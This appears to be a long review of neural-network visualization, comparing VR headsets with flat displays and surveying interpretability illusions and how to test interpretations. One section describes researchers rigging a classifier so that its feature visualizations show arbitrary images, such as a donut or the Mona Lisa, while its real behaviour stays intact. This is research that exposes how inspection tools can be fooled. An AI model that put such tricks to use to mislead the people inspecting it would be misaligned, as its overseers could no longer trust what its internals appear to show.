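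The two pointer distances don't measure the same thing, so the difference between them may not reflect more embodied exploration. A laser pointer magnifies small movements. If a panel is a metre away, turning the wrist by 10 degrees moves the dot about 17 centimetres across it, which is more than half the width of a typical laptop screen. The lesson also surrounded the headset users, so they had to turn their heads to see all of it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the headset may require more movement for the same mental work. The number of clicks, which is easier to compare, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

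They also warn that a lot of movement can mean confusion as easily as interest. Someone who looks back and forth between two layers may be working out how they connect, or may be lost. Among headset users alone, pointer distances ranged from about 70 metres to more than 250. The researchers plan to check whether people who moved more also scored higher. Until then, the 132 metres is evidence about the interface but only weak evidence about learning.

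### How much weight the Purdue result can bear

The similar quiz scores don't prove that the two displays teach equally well, because the experiment was too small. Magana and colleagues aimed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, meaning half a standard deviation, and calculated that they needed 32 people per group. The usual approximation is

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

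where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 sets the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 sets the 80 per cent chance. For d = 0.5 this gives 63, and a more exact calculation gives 64. The team seems to have taken 64 as the total for both groups. With 29 and 27 people, they had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The averages and their spread give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the headset's effect on students' scores that runs from a loss of about three quarters of a question to a gain of about a third of one. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least on this quiz, but a small benefit or a moderate loss is still possible.

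The groups weren't well matched either. Only 9 of the 29 headset users were graduate students, compared with 17 of the 27 laptop users. If graduate students learn this material more easily, the comparison was biased against the headset. The two groups scored about the same on questions before the lesson (3.9 and 4.1 out of 5), but this is a weak check because each person got five questions at random from a set of 14, some of which were about computer chips.

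The groups also differed in how long they spent on those first questions. The headset group averaged 69 seconds and the laptop group 33, even though everyone answered on a tablet before anyone put on a headset. The headset group may have been slower or more careful to begin with, so the headset may not be the only reason their lesson took longer. Magana and colleagues treat the longer sessions as a sign of engagement, but they could equally reflect slower workers or the time it takes to operate the equipment.

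Students also took the quiz with the lesson still in front of them, so their scores measure how well they followed it, not what they would remember a week later. Magana and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice quiz could miss improvement in students' sense of how the layers fit together. They suggest asking students to trace data through the layers or adjust a network, which would be a fairer test of what a walk-in diagram might teach.

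The headset version didn't lead to better quiz scores than the laptop version, even though the laptop wasn't a very strong comparison. Its small screen may have made the lesson less absorbing, and people rated both versions below average for usability (60 for the headset and 58 for the laptop, on a scale where 68 is typical).

### What the other tools show

People have built many more headset displays for neural networks than they have tested. One of the earliest evaluations is *Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality for Machine Learning Newcomers* (2019), by Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center. It describes a virtual room for beginners. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a new picture, called a feature map, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs.

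| Tool | What it displays | Largest scale described | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR-ANN (Oberhauser) | Every unit as a sphere and every weight as a line | 982 units in ten layers | None yet |
| Aachen system (Bellgardt and colleagues) | Convolutional networks as node-link diagrams | A network from a research project | Experts reviewed it |
| German Aerospace Center room (Meissler and colleagues) | Layers as boxes, with filters and feature maps on the walls | A small digit network | 14 people rated it |
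| DeepVisionVR (Linse and colleagues) | Layers as panels covered with feature maps | Popular image classifiers, with tens of thousands of feature maps | Demonstrations by its builders |

None of these four projects appears to have compared its display with a desktop version. The projects differ in scale mostly because of what their builders chose to leave out. VR-ANN draws every connection, so it can only show small networks. DeepVisionVR can handle far larger networks because it shows each layer as a set of pictures, without a line for every weight. The user then has to find the pictures that matter, and glancing at 10,000 feature maps for one second each would take nearly three hours.

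In Oberhauser's VR-ANN, each layer is a transparent box of spheres, and thicker lines stand for larger weights. After the network processes an input, the software colours the five most active routes through it green. Users can also build and train a network without taking off the headset. In the main example, the network sorts irises into three species from four measurements of each flower. Another network has the same four inputs and three outputs but 982 units, far more than such a simple problem needs. It shows that the software can draw that many units, but not that people can learn from the drawing.

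Oberhauser's claim that connections are easier to follow in a headset is based on two pictures of a small network, one in VR-ANN and one in the TensorFlow Playground, a browser-based teaching tool. The path-tracing experiments make the claim believable for sparse networks, but not for fully connected ones. The green routes probably improve readability more than the headset does.

Bellgardt and colleagues, who had a more demanding audience in mind, adapted their system to a real machine-learning project, which according to Oberhauser involved image processing for a robot. They then asked experts to review the system, and the experts perceived it as helpful. This is encouraging, because experts could easily have dismissed the diagram as a toy. But they may not have discovered anything with it, and without a second display for comparison, the review can't show whether the headset itself helped.

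In the German Aerospace Center's room, a model of the network lies on the floor in front of the user. Selecting a layer shows its input, filters and output on the wall behind. The example network includes a layer with 32 filters and one with 128 hidden units. Fourteen people tried the room, all from computer science and most with little or no knowledge of convolutional networks. They said their knowledge had improved, and half said the headset shut out distractions. Seven also thought the visualization could work as a desktop application.

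Participants read an introductory text before they put the headset on, and rated their own knowledge after each stage, but didn't take a test. Meissler and colleagues accept that people may have felt they learned more because they spent more time on the topic, but conclude that the headset "does not distract people from learning", which self-ratings can't establish. They propose a follow-up study comparing the headset with a desktop version, and *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality* repeated the suggestion four years later.

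Such a study wouldn't be expensive. VR-ANN and the German Aerospace Center's room both run on Unity, a game engine that can draw the same 3D scene on a monitor. The builders could give half the users a headset and the other half a monitor and mouse, and ask everyone the same questions. A flat version would take more work, but comparing the headset with it would matter more, since Yang and colleagues found that people judged accuracy from flat plots about as well as from 3D ones.

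Other tools let users change a network as well as look at it. VanHorn and colleagues built a system that lets biomedical professionals assemble networks by hand. They argue that existing 3D platforms overload non-experts with information, and that a headset can help because it lets people inspect everything freely. The opposite seems just as plausible, since being inside a crowded diagram doesn't remove anything from it. Oberhauser also describes AIive, which represents a network through a 3D graph and sound, and lets people adjust the network's parameters with virtual hands.

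### Language models and expert users

Most current interpretability research concerns language models, and the people who would use a serious tool are experts. But no study published since the start of 2025 appears to have tested a headset display of a language model or compared a headset with a screen using interpretability researchers as participants.

The closest study is a student project, SemanticGPT, which Desai ran as a class study in spring 2026. It shows how GPT-2's activations for an ambiguous word change from layer to layer, as a path. It uses four test sentences, two with "bat" and two with "bank". In one sentence the bat is in a cave, so the path should end among words for animals, while in another somebody swings a bat, so the path should lead towards sports. Eight classmates used both a Meta Quest 3 headset version and an equivalent flat web version, and half of them started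 with each.

The design is better than that of many larger projects because the two versions show the same content, each person serves as their own comparison, and each sentence has a known correct answer. With eight people, though, the study would probably miss a modest benefit. It has a good chance of detecting a difference between the displays only if the average difference is larger than its typical variation from person to person.

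If the test words have obvious meanings, participants can also answer correctly without looking at the model. For example, anyone who reads a sentence about a bat in a cave knows that the bat is an animal. Better questions would be about something that only the display reveals, such as the layer at which the model resolves the word's meaning. It would be better still to have participants predict which new sentences the model will misinterpret.

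Showing one word's path also avoids having to display the whole network. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, roughly 1,500 times as many as the largest network in VR-ANN. Any display has to leave out nearly all of them, and how well the software selects what to show may matter more than whether people view it in a headset.

Flat-screen alternatives are also improving. Cho et al. (2026) describe Transformer Explainer, an interactive web tool that teaches how transformers (the type of network behind most language models) work. More than 490,000 people have used it, and in a user study it significantly improved understanding and engagement. Studies of headset lessons on transformers should compare them with a tool like this.

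*NeuroViz* (2026) presents a web tool that shows a network's calculations and weight changes step by step during training. It sets a useful example by comparing the tool with six established visualization tools in a study with 31 people. Its measures are less demanding, because usability, perceived mental effort, perceived trust and users' comments all depend on people's impressions.

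## When a visible pattern is not what the network computes

A viewer who reads every point and label in a display correctly can still end up with a false idea of the network. Most pictures show which inputs activate a unit, or which activations lie close together, and the viewer has to guess from that what the network is doing. Most experiments on such guesses used flat screens, but headset tools show the same kinds of picture, so better depth or a wider view wouldn't protect their users from wrong guesses.

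### One neuron, several meanings

A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many inputs through the network and read the ones that activate the neuron most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They started with 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The questions that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so the neuron seemed to respond to songs.

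The same neuron looked quite different when the model processed other text. The top sentences from a Wikipedia dataset opened with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from online novels, someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets, compared with 14 per cent of the random samples. But the patterns changed with the source, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four text collections.

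Bolukbasi and colleagues also chose random directions in the 768-dimensional space and collected the top sentences for each. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of these sets. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, so if it looks as meaningful as a neuron does, a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything. The random directions are a baseline here, as random walks are for training paths.

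The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be near each other and share a subject. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different group of sentences at its edge. Someone who walked to the edge of the Quora cloud in a headset might find a group of questions about songs, but they would be wrong to conclude that the direction they had walked in meant "songs".

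Some of the patterns also came from the annotators: one found almost three times as many per direction as another. But not every meaning was an illusion, since some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in all four collections, and this happened far more often than expected by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

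### A feather unit that draws a donut

People also use synthetic images, like those in DeepVisionVR, to find out what activates a unit in an image network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that such an image can be unrelated to what the unit normally does.

They started with a trained classifier, Inception-V1, and wired in a few extra units. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, and D that of a unit that responds to donuts. A new unit, E, outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic image. In effect, the circuit then computes

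B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C,

where k is a very large number. When the network processes a photograph, E is 1, which forces B to zero and makes A equal to F, so the unit responds to feathers. When software synthesises an image for the unit, E is 0, C is zero and A equals D, so the software draws a donut.

A circuit like this for every output unit let the researchers make the synthetic images show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They used a second trick to make all 512 units in one layer of another network produce almost the same image, without changing that network's accuracy.

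The rigged unit would pass DeepVisionVR's check, in which the user carries the image back to the input, because the donut image does excite the unit. To discover the trick, the user would have to carry photographs of donuts and feathers to the input.

Few networks contain deliberate traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. For each layer, they measured how closely the activations for a synthetic image of a class resembled those for photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third, so the network seems to process the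 two kinds of image along largely different paths.

They also proved that no method of interpreting such images is guaranteed to work. Synthesis finds the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activation, but these don't determine how the unit responds to other inputs. Even if the unit computes a convex function, which has a very simple shape, you can't reliably predict whether its activation for a new input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so synthetic images could still be useful for most units in practice. Finding out requires tests with people.

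### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test on the same classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants studied reference images for one channel, then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated that channel. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

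Ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images, and 92 per cent with real photographs that strongly activated the channel. They were also more confident with the photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where 23 people chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than beginners in that experiment.

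In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the comparison on 767 units from nine image models, with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs worked better than synthetic images for every model. Neither larger models nor more training data made units easier to understand, and none of the newer models had units that were easier to understand than Inception-V1's.

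People scored about 80 per cent with photographs, but the two images they chose between came from opposite extremes of the unit's response. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly harder by using images from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, scores fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. Participants had learned what a unit's most extreme inputs look like but little about its ordinary behaviour.

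Even the 80 per cent partly reflects elimination, because participants also saw the images that activate the unit least and could sometimes use them to rule out the wrong answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have dropped to 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, but they scored 60.0 per cent on one model and 53.6 on another. The first model had scored higher in the original test, by 83 per cent to 80, but it scores lower when these new baselines are subtracted, by 23 points to about 26.

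### Newer images and newer units

These experiments are partly out of date, because the methods for synthesising images have improved. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs that excite the unit, rather than maximising the unit's activation. This also addresses part of Geirhos's objection, because the target activations come from real images.

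In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images as much better matches for a class name or a set of photographs than images from older methods. Their own descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the correct class. The network itself, ResNet-50, correctly classified 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class images, but only 29 per cent of those from MACO, an earlier method.

VITAL's images are clearly easier to recognise, but that may not help anyone who can already look at the photographs. The software builds each image to resemble the photographs in the network's internal activations, so we should expect the two to match well if it works at all. The ratings don't measure whether people can predict a unit's response better with VITAL's images than with the photographs. Earlier synthetic images did worse than photographs on that test.

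Many researchers now study the candidate features of sparse autoencoders, which should mix fewer meanings than single neurons do. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers gave randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 32.6 for neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 people whether each feature was interpretable, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the options. These ratings measure whether a feature seems clear, and neuron 221 also seemed clear to anyone who read only the Quora questions.

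A few recent studies have asked people to use their interpretations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed 16 people the images that most activated two features of an image model. Most participants correctly named the concepts, branches and water, but found it harder to predict how strongly each feature would respond to different parts of new images. The average correlation between their predictions and the actual responses was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while a language model that read only captions reached 0.66 and 0.88. Two features are too few to generalise from, but the gap between naming a feature and predicting its responses is a good reason to prefer prediction tests like the one Barez and colleagues propose.

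In *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted when features of a language model would be active, and GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. This supports using GPT-5-mini as a cheaper substitute for human judges, but a misleading pattern could still lead both to the same wrong answer.

Top examples also can't show where a feature fails to activate. If all of a feature's examples mention watermelons, a reader will probably call it a watermelon feature, but it may be inactive on many other sentences about watermelons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts that resembled each feature's examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

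To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, people compared them with the real examples without knowing which was which. They judged 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, and said the same of 83 per cent of actual examples. The features therefore responded to only some of the texts that fit their apparent patterns. Only about 6 per cent of the clear-looking features failed on half or more of the texts, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four fifths of their original sample, including rare features, and acknowledge that this may have favoured simple ones.

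### Feeling sure

Colin and colleagues also ran the largest of these recent tests, on sparse features from six image models. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing where it was active in them, and a synthetic image. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

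| Model | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, but they had the lowest click scores on its features and agreed least about what the features represented. The confidence ratings cover a narrow range, so they don't show that DINOv2 made people greatly overconfident. But participants were about equally confident whether they understood a model's features well or badly, so their confidence did little to indicate when they had misunderstood.

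People's confidence sometimes matches their accuracy. Borowski's participants were both more confident and more accurate with real photographs. The risk of being misled by confidence is greater when a study measures only how people feel, as *NeuroViz* did. Its new tool had the highest average trust rating, 4.20 out of 5, and more than 70 per cent of participants said the visualizations had substantially increased their sense that training was transparent.

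Professional experience doesn't remove the problem either. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the visualizations showed.

The evidence from headsets is less direct. Headset users in the Purdue study were more satisfied with their lesson but scored no better, and students in Makransky's study felt more present in the laboratory but learned less. Neither satisfaction nor presence is confidence in a particular conclusion. Nobody appears to have measured both how sure headset users are of an interpretation of a network and whether that interpretation is right. The claim that immersion makes people overconfident about neural networks is therefore an inference from evidence on flat displays.

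The inference is plausible, since an impressive view could make a pattern feel more like a discovery. But a headset might also help people notice exceptions to a pattern. An experiment could test this using Bolukbasi's random directions. Half the participants would look for patterns in a headset and half on a monitor. Both groups would see some views based on neurons and others based on random directions, and would rate their confidence in the patterns they found. If the headset raised confidence equally for both kinds of view, it would be making people more confident without helping them tell the two apart.

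### Testing what the eye finds

Someone who favors visual exploration can accept all of this and still argue that a picture only has to suggest a hypothesis worth testing, and that a misleading picture does little harm if the test exposes the error. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend synthetic images for exploring a network but not for confirming a conclusion about it.

In a session with *ConceptViz* (2025), a flat-screen tool for exploring the features of language models, one guess held up and another did not. The user found feature 6610, whose label referred to superheroes, in a cluster of features related to individual people. Text containing superheroes' names activated it strongly. The user then tried "steering", which means changing a feature's strength while the model writes, and could control which characters appeared in the text. The feature therefore affected the model's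 output in the way its label suggested.

Most of the related features were far away on the display, but feature 9638 was close by. When the user tried some examples, it was active for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter, but not for traditional heroes such as Hercules. The two neighboring features did have something in common, but a viewer could easily have assumed that both responded to heroes. In this case, trying new inputs was enough to reject that guess, without changing anything inside the model.

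Steering a feature far beyond its normal strength may make the model respond in ways it never would with ordinary text, much as a synthetic image can take an unusual path through a classifier. Deleting the feature while the model processes ordinary text is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model got worse at line breaking, but its other predictions hardly changed.

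In the digit network, a guess about what a unit does can pass every test with new inputs and still fail an intervention. Suppose one hidden unit has an activation of 2.0 for every 7 and zero for every other digit. It will look like a perfect detector of 7s on any display, and new images of 7s will confirm this. But if its weight into each of the ten output units is 0.5, setting it to zero on an image of a 7 lowers all ten scores by 1.0 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

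The network turns scores into probabilities with the formula

probability of a digit = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all ten digits.

Lowering every score by 1.0 divides both the numerator and the denominator by e, so the probabilities don't change. The pattern is real, but the network's answer doesn't depend on it. A trained network is unlikely to have exactly equal weights, but nearly equal ones would have nearly the same result.

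Something similar may happen in real networks. Morcos and colleagues (2018) deleted units from trained networks and found that how selectively a unit responded to one class was a poor guide to how much deleting it hurt performance. Borowski and colleagues cite Morcos's group as suggesting that units with easily understandable features play a less important role than others.

Researchers are also starting to include the results of interventions in visual explanations. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a benchmark in which some explanations of a visual feature include reconstructed images with the feature amplified and suppressed, alongside the usual images that activate it most. A judge then predicts which of two new images activates the feature more. So far the judge is an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, but people could take the same test on a monitor or in a headset.

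## Choosing a display for an interpretability task

A picture can suggest a false idea about a network as easily as a true one, so a good display for interpretability also has to make ideas easy to check. In 2026 researchers mostly use flat pages of text, with a few diagrams and maps for finding the right page.

### What researchers look at in 2026

According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026), people usually study a sparse autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate each one most, browsing from feature to feature, or searching for a topic. A feature's page on Neuronpedia lists those texts, along with the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce next. It also shows how often the feature is active and lets the reader try new text. For one feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which a language model labelled "the concept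 of drift", Neuronpedia drew its examples from 238,145 prompts of 512 word fragments each, or about 122 million in total. The reader sees only a small selection chosen by the software.

Attribution graphs have had a public viewer since May 2025, when Anthropic released its tracing method as free software with an interactive display on Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). By April 2026, the viewer could also show attention for one small model, using triangles alongside the circles for other features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Selecting a node opens its page of examples, so anyone who follows a path through the graph soon goes back to reading.

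In May 2026, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar tool for attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words each word draws on. Users pick a head from a flat scatterplot and then read coloured text. Hovering over a word shows which earlier words the head connects it to. A month later, Neuronpedia offered the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

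Researchers also use zoomable maps. Apple's Embedding Atlas (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) draws items such as reviews as points on a flat UMAP projection, linked to charts and a table. Clicking a point shows its text. An earlier browser tool, the Embedding Projector (2016), lets people rotate a 3D cloud of projected points with a mouse. Ren and colleagues call it one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind.

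In one study, *NeuroViz*, 31 students rated a 3D walkthrough of a small language model at 67.2 out of 100 for usability and the flat Transformer Explainer at 66.9. The two tools are quite different, so the ratings provide little evidence about the effect of 3D, but they don't suggest that students found it a great help.

When interpretability researchers look at features, they probably spend most of that time reading text, though nobody seems to have measured it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who label the nodes of a graph rely mainly on the top example texts and on the words each node promotes or suppresses. Newer tools add more text. For example, Neuronpedia now hosts "natural language autoencoders", which translate activations directly into sentences.

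### Matching five tasks to displays

The table gives a starting point for five common tasks. "Tested" means that an experiment compared displays, or compared people with software, on something close to the task. "Inferred" means that the recommendation is based on evidence from other tasks.

| Task | What decides the display | Start with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot odd groups in a map of activations | True dimensionality, and whether there are labels to colour by | Linked flat plots if there are labels, a rotatable 3D plot on a screen if not | Tested on other data, and in part on activations |
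| Check whether a representation forms a curve or surface | True dimensionality | A rotatable 3D plot on a screen, then a fit in more dimensions | Inferred |
| Follow a chain of influence in a pruned graph | Links per node | Automated grouping, then a flat diagram | Grouping tested, display inferred |
| Read exact values and example texts | Precision and amount of text | Flat pages on a large screen | Tested in part |
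| Search through a million features | Scale | Automated search, then a flat map of the results | Inferred |

A headset is not the first choice for any of these, but it is a reasonable second choice for the first and third.

For finding odd groups, the experiments support using a 3D view when clusters are unlabelled and a static 2D plot when classes are coloured. They show no clear gain from viewing the 3D plot in a headset, but someone who already owns one loses little by using it, provided the point cloud is within arm's reach and can be turned by hand.

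**Curves and surfaces.** Researchers who find curves and surfaces in a model's activations often draw them in three dimensions but analyze them in more. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, for example, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in 64 dimensions. The paper's figure uses three dimensions and shows the days in order around a loop.

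A loop through seven points is easy to see on any screen, so a headset adds little, but viewers need a warning that straight-line distances can mislead. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far apart the model's answers were, as probability distributions, and compared this with distances in activation space. For questions about people's ages, distance between answers had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the curve, but only 0.36 with straight-line distance. Viewers naturally judge the straight gap across a bend, which for ages is a poor guide to how much the model's answers differ.

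They then tested the curve by intervening on the activation. When they moved it along the curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses a similarly careful method, keeping enough components to explain 90 per cent of the variance before intervening. The 3D plot is useful for guessing which kind of curve to fit.

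**Chains of influence.** The path-tracing experiments favour 3D for networks with a few links per node, but attribution graphs often have far more. The practical remedy is to simplify the diagram by grouping features that do the same job into "supernodes". Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini, a small language model, group the features using a description of each one. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

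To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For 97 of 100 questions of this kind, the method found a group for the middle step, which is Texas in this example. Switching that group off made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's strength made that answer more likely. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the software's groups were at least about as easy to interpret as the human-made groups, by automated measures.

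Grouping also makes the choice of display less important. In the fullest version, the software sorted an average of 208 features into about eight groups per graph. Eight groups can have at most 28 links between them, few enough to read on paper. But grouping loses detail. On arithmetic problems, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. An analyst who needs the individual features could expand one group at a time, and try a rotatable 3D layout if the links are still hard to follow. A headset might then help a little more by adding stereoscopic depth.

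People don't have an obvious advantage at naming the groups either. Arora and colleagues scored descriptions of eight groups by how well another model could use them to predict the groups' behaviour. Human and machine descriptions of what activates a group scored almost the same (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). Machine descriptions of what a group does to the output scored higher than human ones (0.81 against 0.65).

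Exact numbers and text belong on a flat surface that faces the reader. The notebook and wall-display experiments suggest that screen area also matters, and a second monitor is probably the cheapest way to get more of it.

When an analyst knows which directions matter, a flat chart can show more of them than a 3D plot has axes. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tried this in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activation space for each of six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. If **a** is the model's list of activations just before it replies and **v** is the direction for a trait, the score is

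(**a** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²,

which measures how far the activations lie along **v**, in units of **v**'s own length. A ring-shaped chart beside the chat window showed all six.

In a randomised study of 246 people, those who saw a chart anticipated and evaluated the chatbot's behaviour 0.36 standard deviations better than those who saw only the chat. That would put the average chart user at about the 64th percentile of the chat-only group. A chart that updated with every message worked better than a static one, and the charts also reduced people's overconfidence in their predictions. This is unusually direct evidence that looking at activations can help people predict what a model will do. The study supports using well-chosen flat charts, but it didn't test a 3D or immersive version, so it doesn't rule out a better display.

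**A million features.** Neuronpedia's search covers 50 million features, so the first pass has to be automatic. Neuronpedia can search labels by meaning, or run text through a model and return the features that respond most. *ConceptViz* and *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) both use concept searches to find relevant features, and offer flat maps for exploring them.

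Search works only when the analyst knows what to ask for. For open-ended exploration, Patel and colleagues used software to annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and a stronger model to rate how interesting each graph was. They read the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model being studied had to continue a sentence in which a highway follows "the North". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

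Marcílio-Jr and Eler's Concept Explorer instead maps 36,864 features of a small language model, starting with a few landmarks that the user can expand into finer detail. It places features by the wording of their machine-written labels, so neighbouring features have similar descriptions but may not have similar activations. White's mislabelled "muscle" feature would appear among the muscle features, and looking more closely at the map would not reveal the error. Neither this map nor Embedding Atlas has had a user study. A flat map can at least display this many features, since Embedding Atlas draws 4 million points smoothly on a laptop.

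### One cluster from start to finish

Suppose an analyst makes a 3D UMAP plot of the digit network's hidden layer, using half the test images and saving the rest for later. The plot contains about 500 7s, and 30 of them sit in a clump apart from the others. Several have a short bar through the stem, as many Europeans write a 7. The analyst guesses that the network represents crossed 7s separately. (All the results in this example are invented.)

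Luger and colleagues' HeadVis includes a PCA plot for every attention head, but they treat the plot as "a hypothesis-generation tool rather than a test". The clump should likewise be used to generate hypotheses rather than to test them.

**Compare it with a null model.** A good null model copies everything about the 7s except the clump. The analyst takes the hidden units' totals before the network replaces negative ones with zero, and generates 500 fake 7s whose totals have the same averages and correlations but follow a bell curve. Then the negatives become zero, as in the real network. The analyst makes 199 such clouds, runs the same UMAP on each, and has one clustering program find the most separate group in every plot, real or fake, and score its separation. If k fake clouds score at least as high as the real one, data without a clump would do this well about

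(k + 1) ÷ 200

of the time. With ten or more such clouds the figure is above 5 per cent, and the analyst drops the clump.

Comparing a result with blind guessing isn't enough. Patel and colleagues grouped features at random and had a model pick out a group's member from ten candidates. The model succeeded 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

The analyst then redraws the data as a PCA plot and as several more UMAP plots with different random seeds and settings, and drops any clump that appears with only one seed. PCA can miss a real group, so the deciding test should use all 128 dimensions. For each of the clump's 30 members, the analyst finds the ten nearest 7s in the full space and counts how many are also members. If the clump were a random selection, the average would be about 0.6. But UMAP draws neighbours together even in data with no real groups,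 so it is fairer to compare the count with the same count for groups in the fake clouds. If the real count is no higher, the analyst drops the clump.

A second view doesn't always settle the question. For one attention head that Luger and colleagues studied, PCA separated three behaviours (involving years, long words and line breaks) in each of three sets of activations. For another head, PCA showed one continuous cloud, and they had to use other methods.

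**Reading the examples.** The analyst uses the other half of the images, and counts a 7 as a member of the clump if it lies closer to the clump's average than to the average of the remaining 7s. A colleague who doesn't know which images are members marks every 7 that has a bar. Suppose 24 of the 30 members have a bar, and 16 of the other 470. The bar is then far more common in the clump (80 per cent) than outside it (3 per cent). The analyst would drop the label "crossed 7s" if the two rates were about equal. The label is still too broad, because 16 of the 40 crossed 7s lie outside the clump. A narrower label, such as "7s with long bars", might fit better.

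The label may still be wrong, because people who cross their 7s may also slant them or press harder. To check, the analyst erases the bar from some 7s in the clump and draws one on some plain 7s. If the edited images stay where they were, something else defines the clump and the analyst drops the label.

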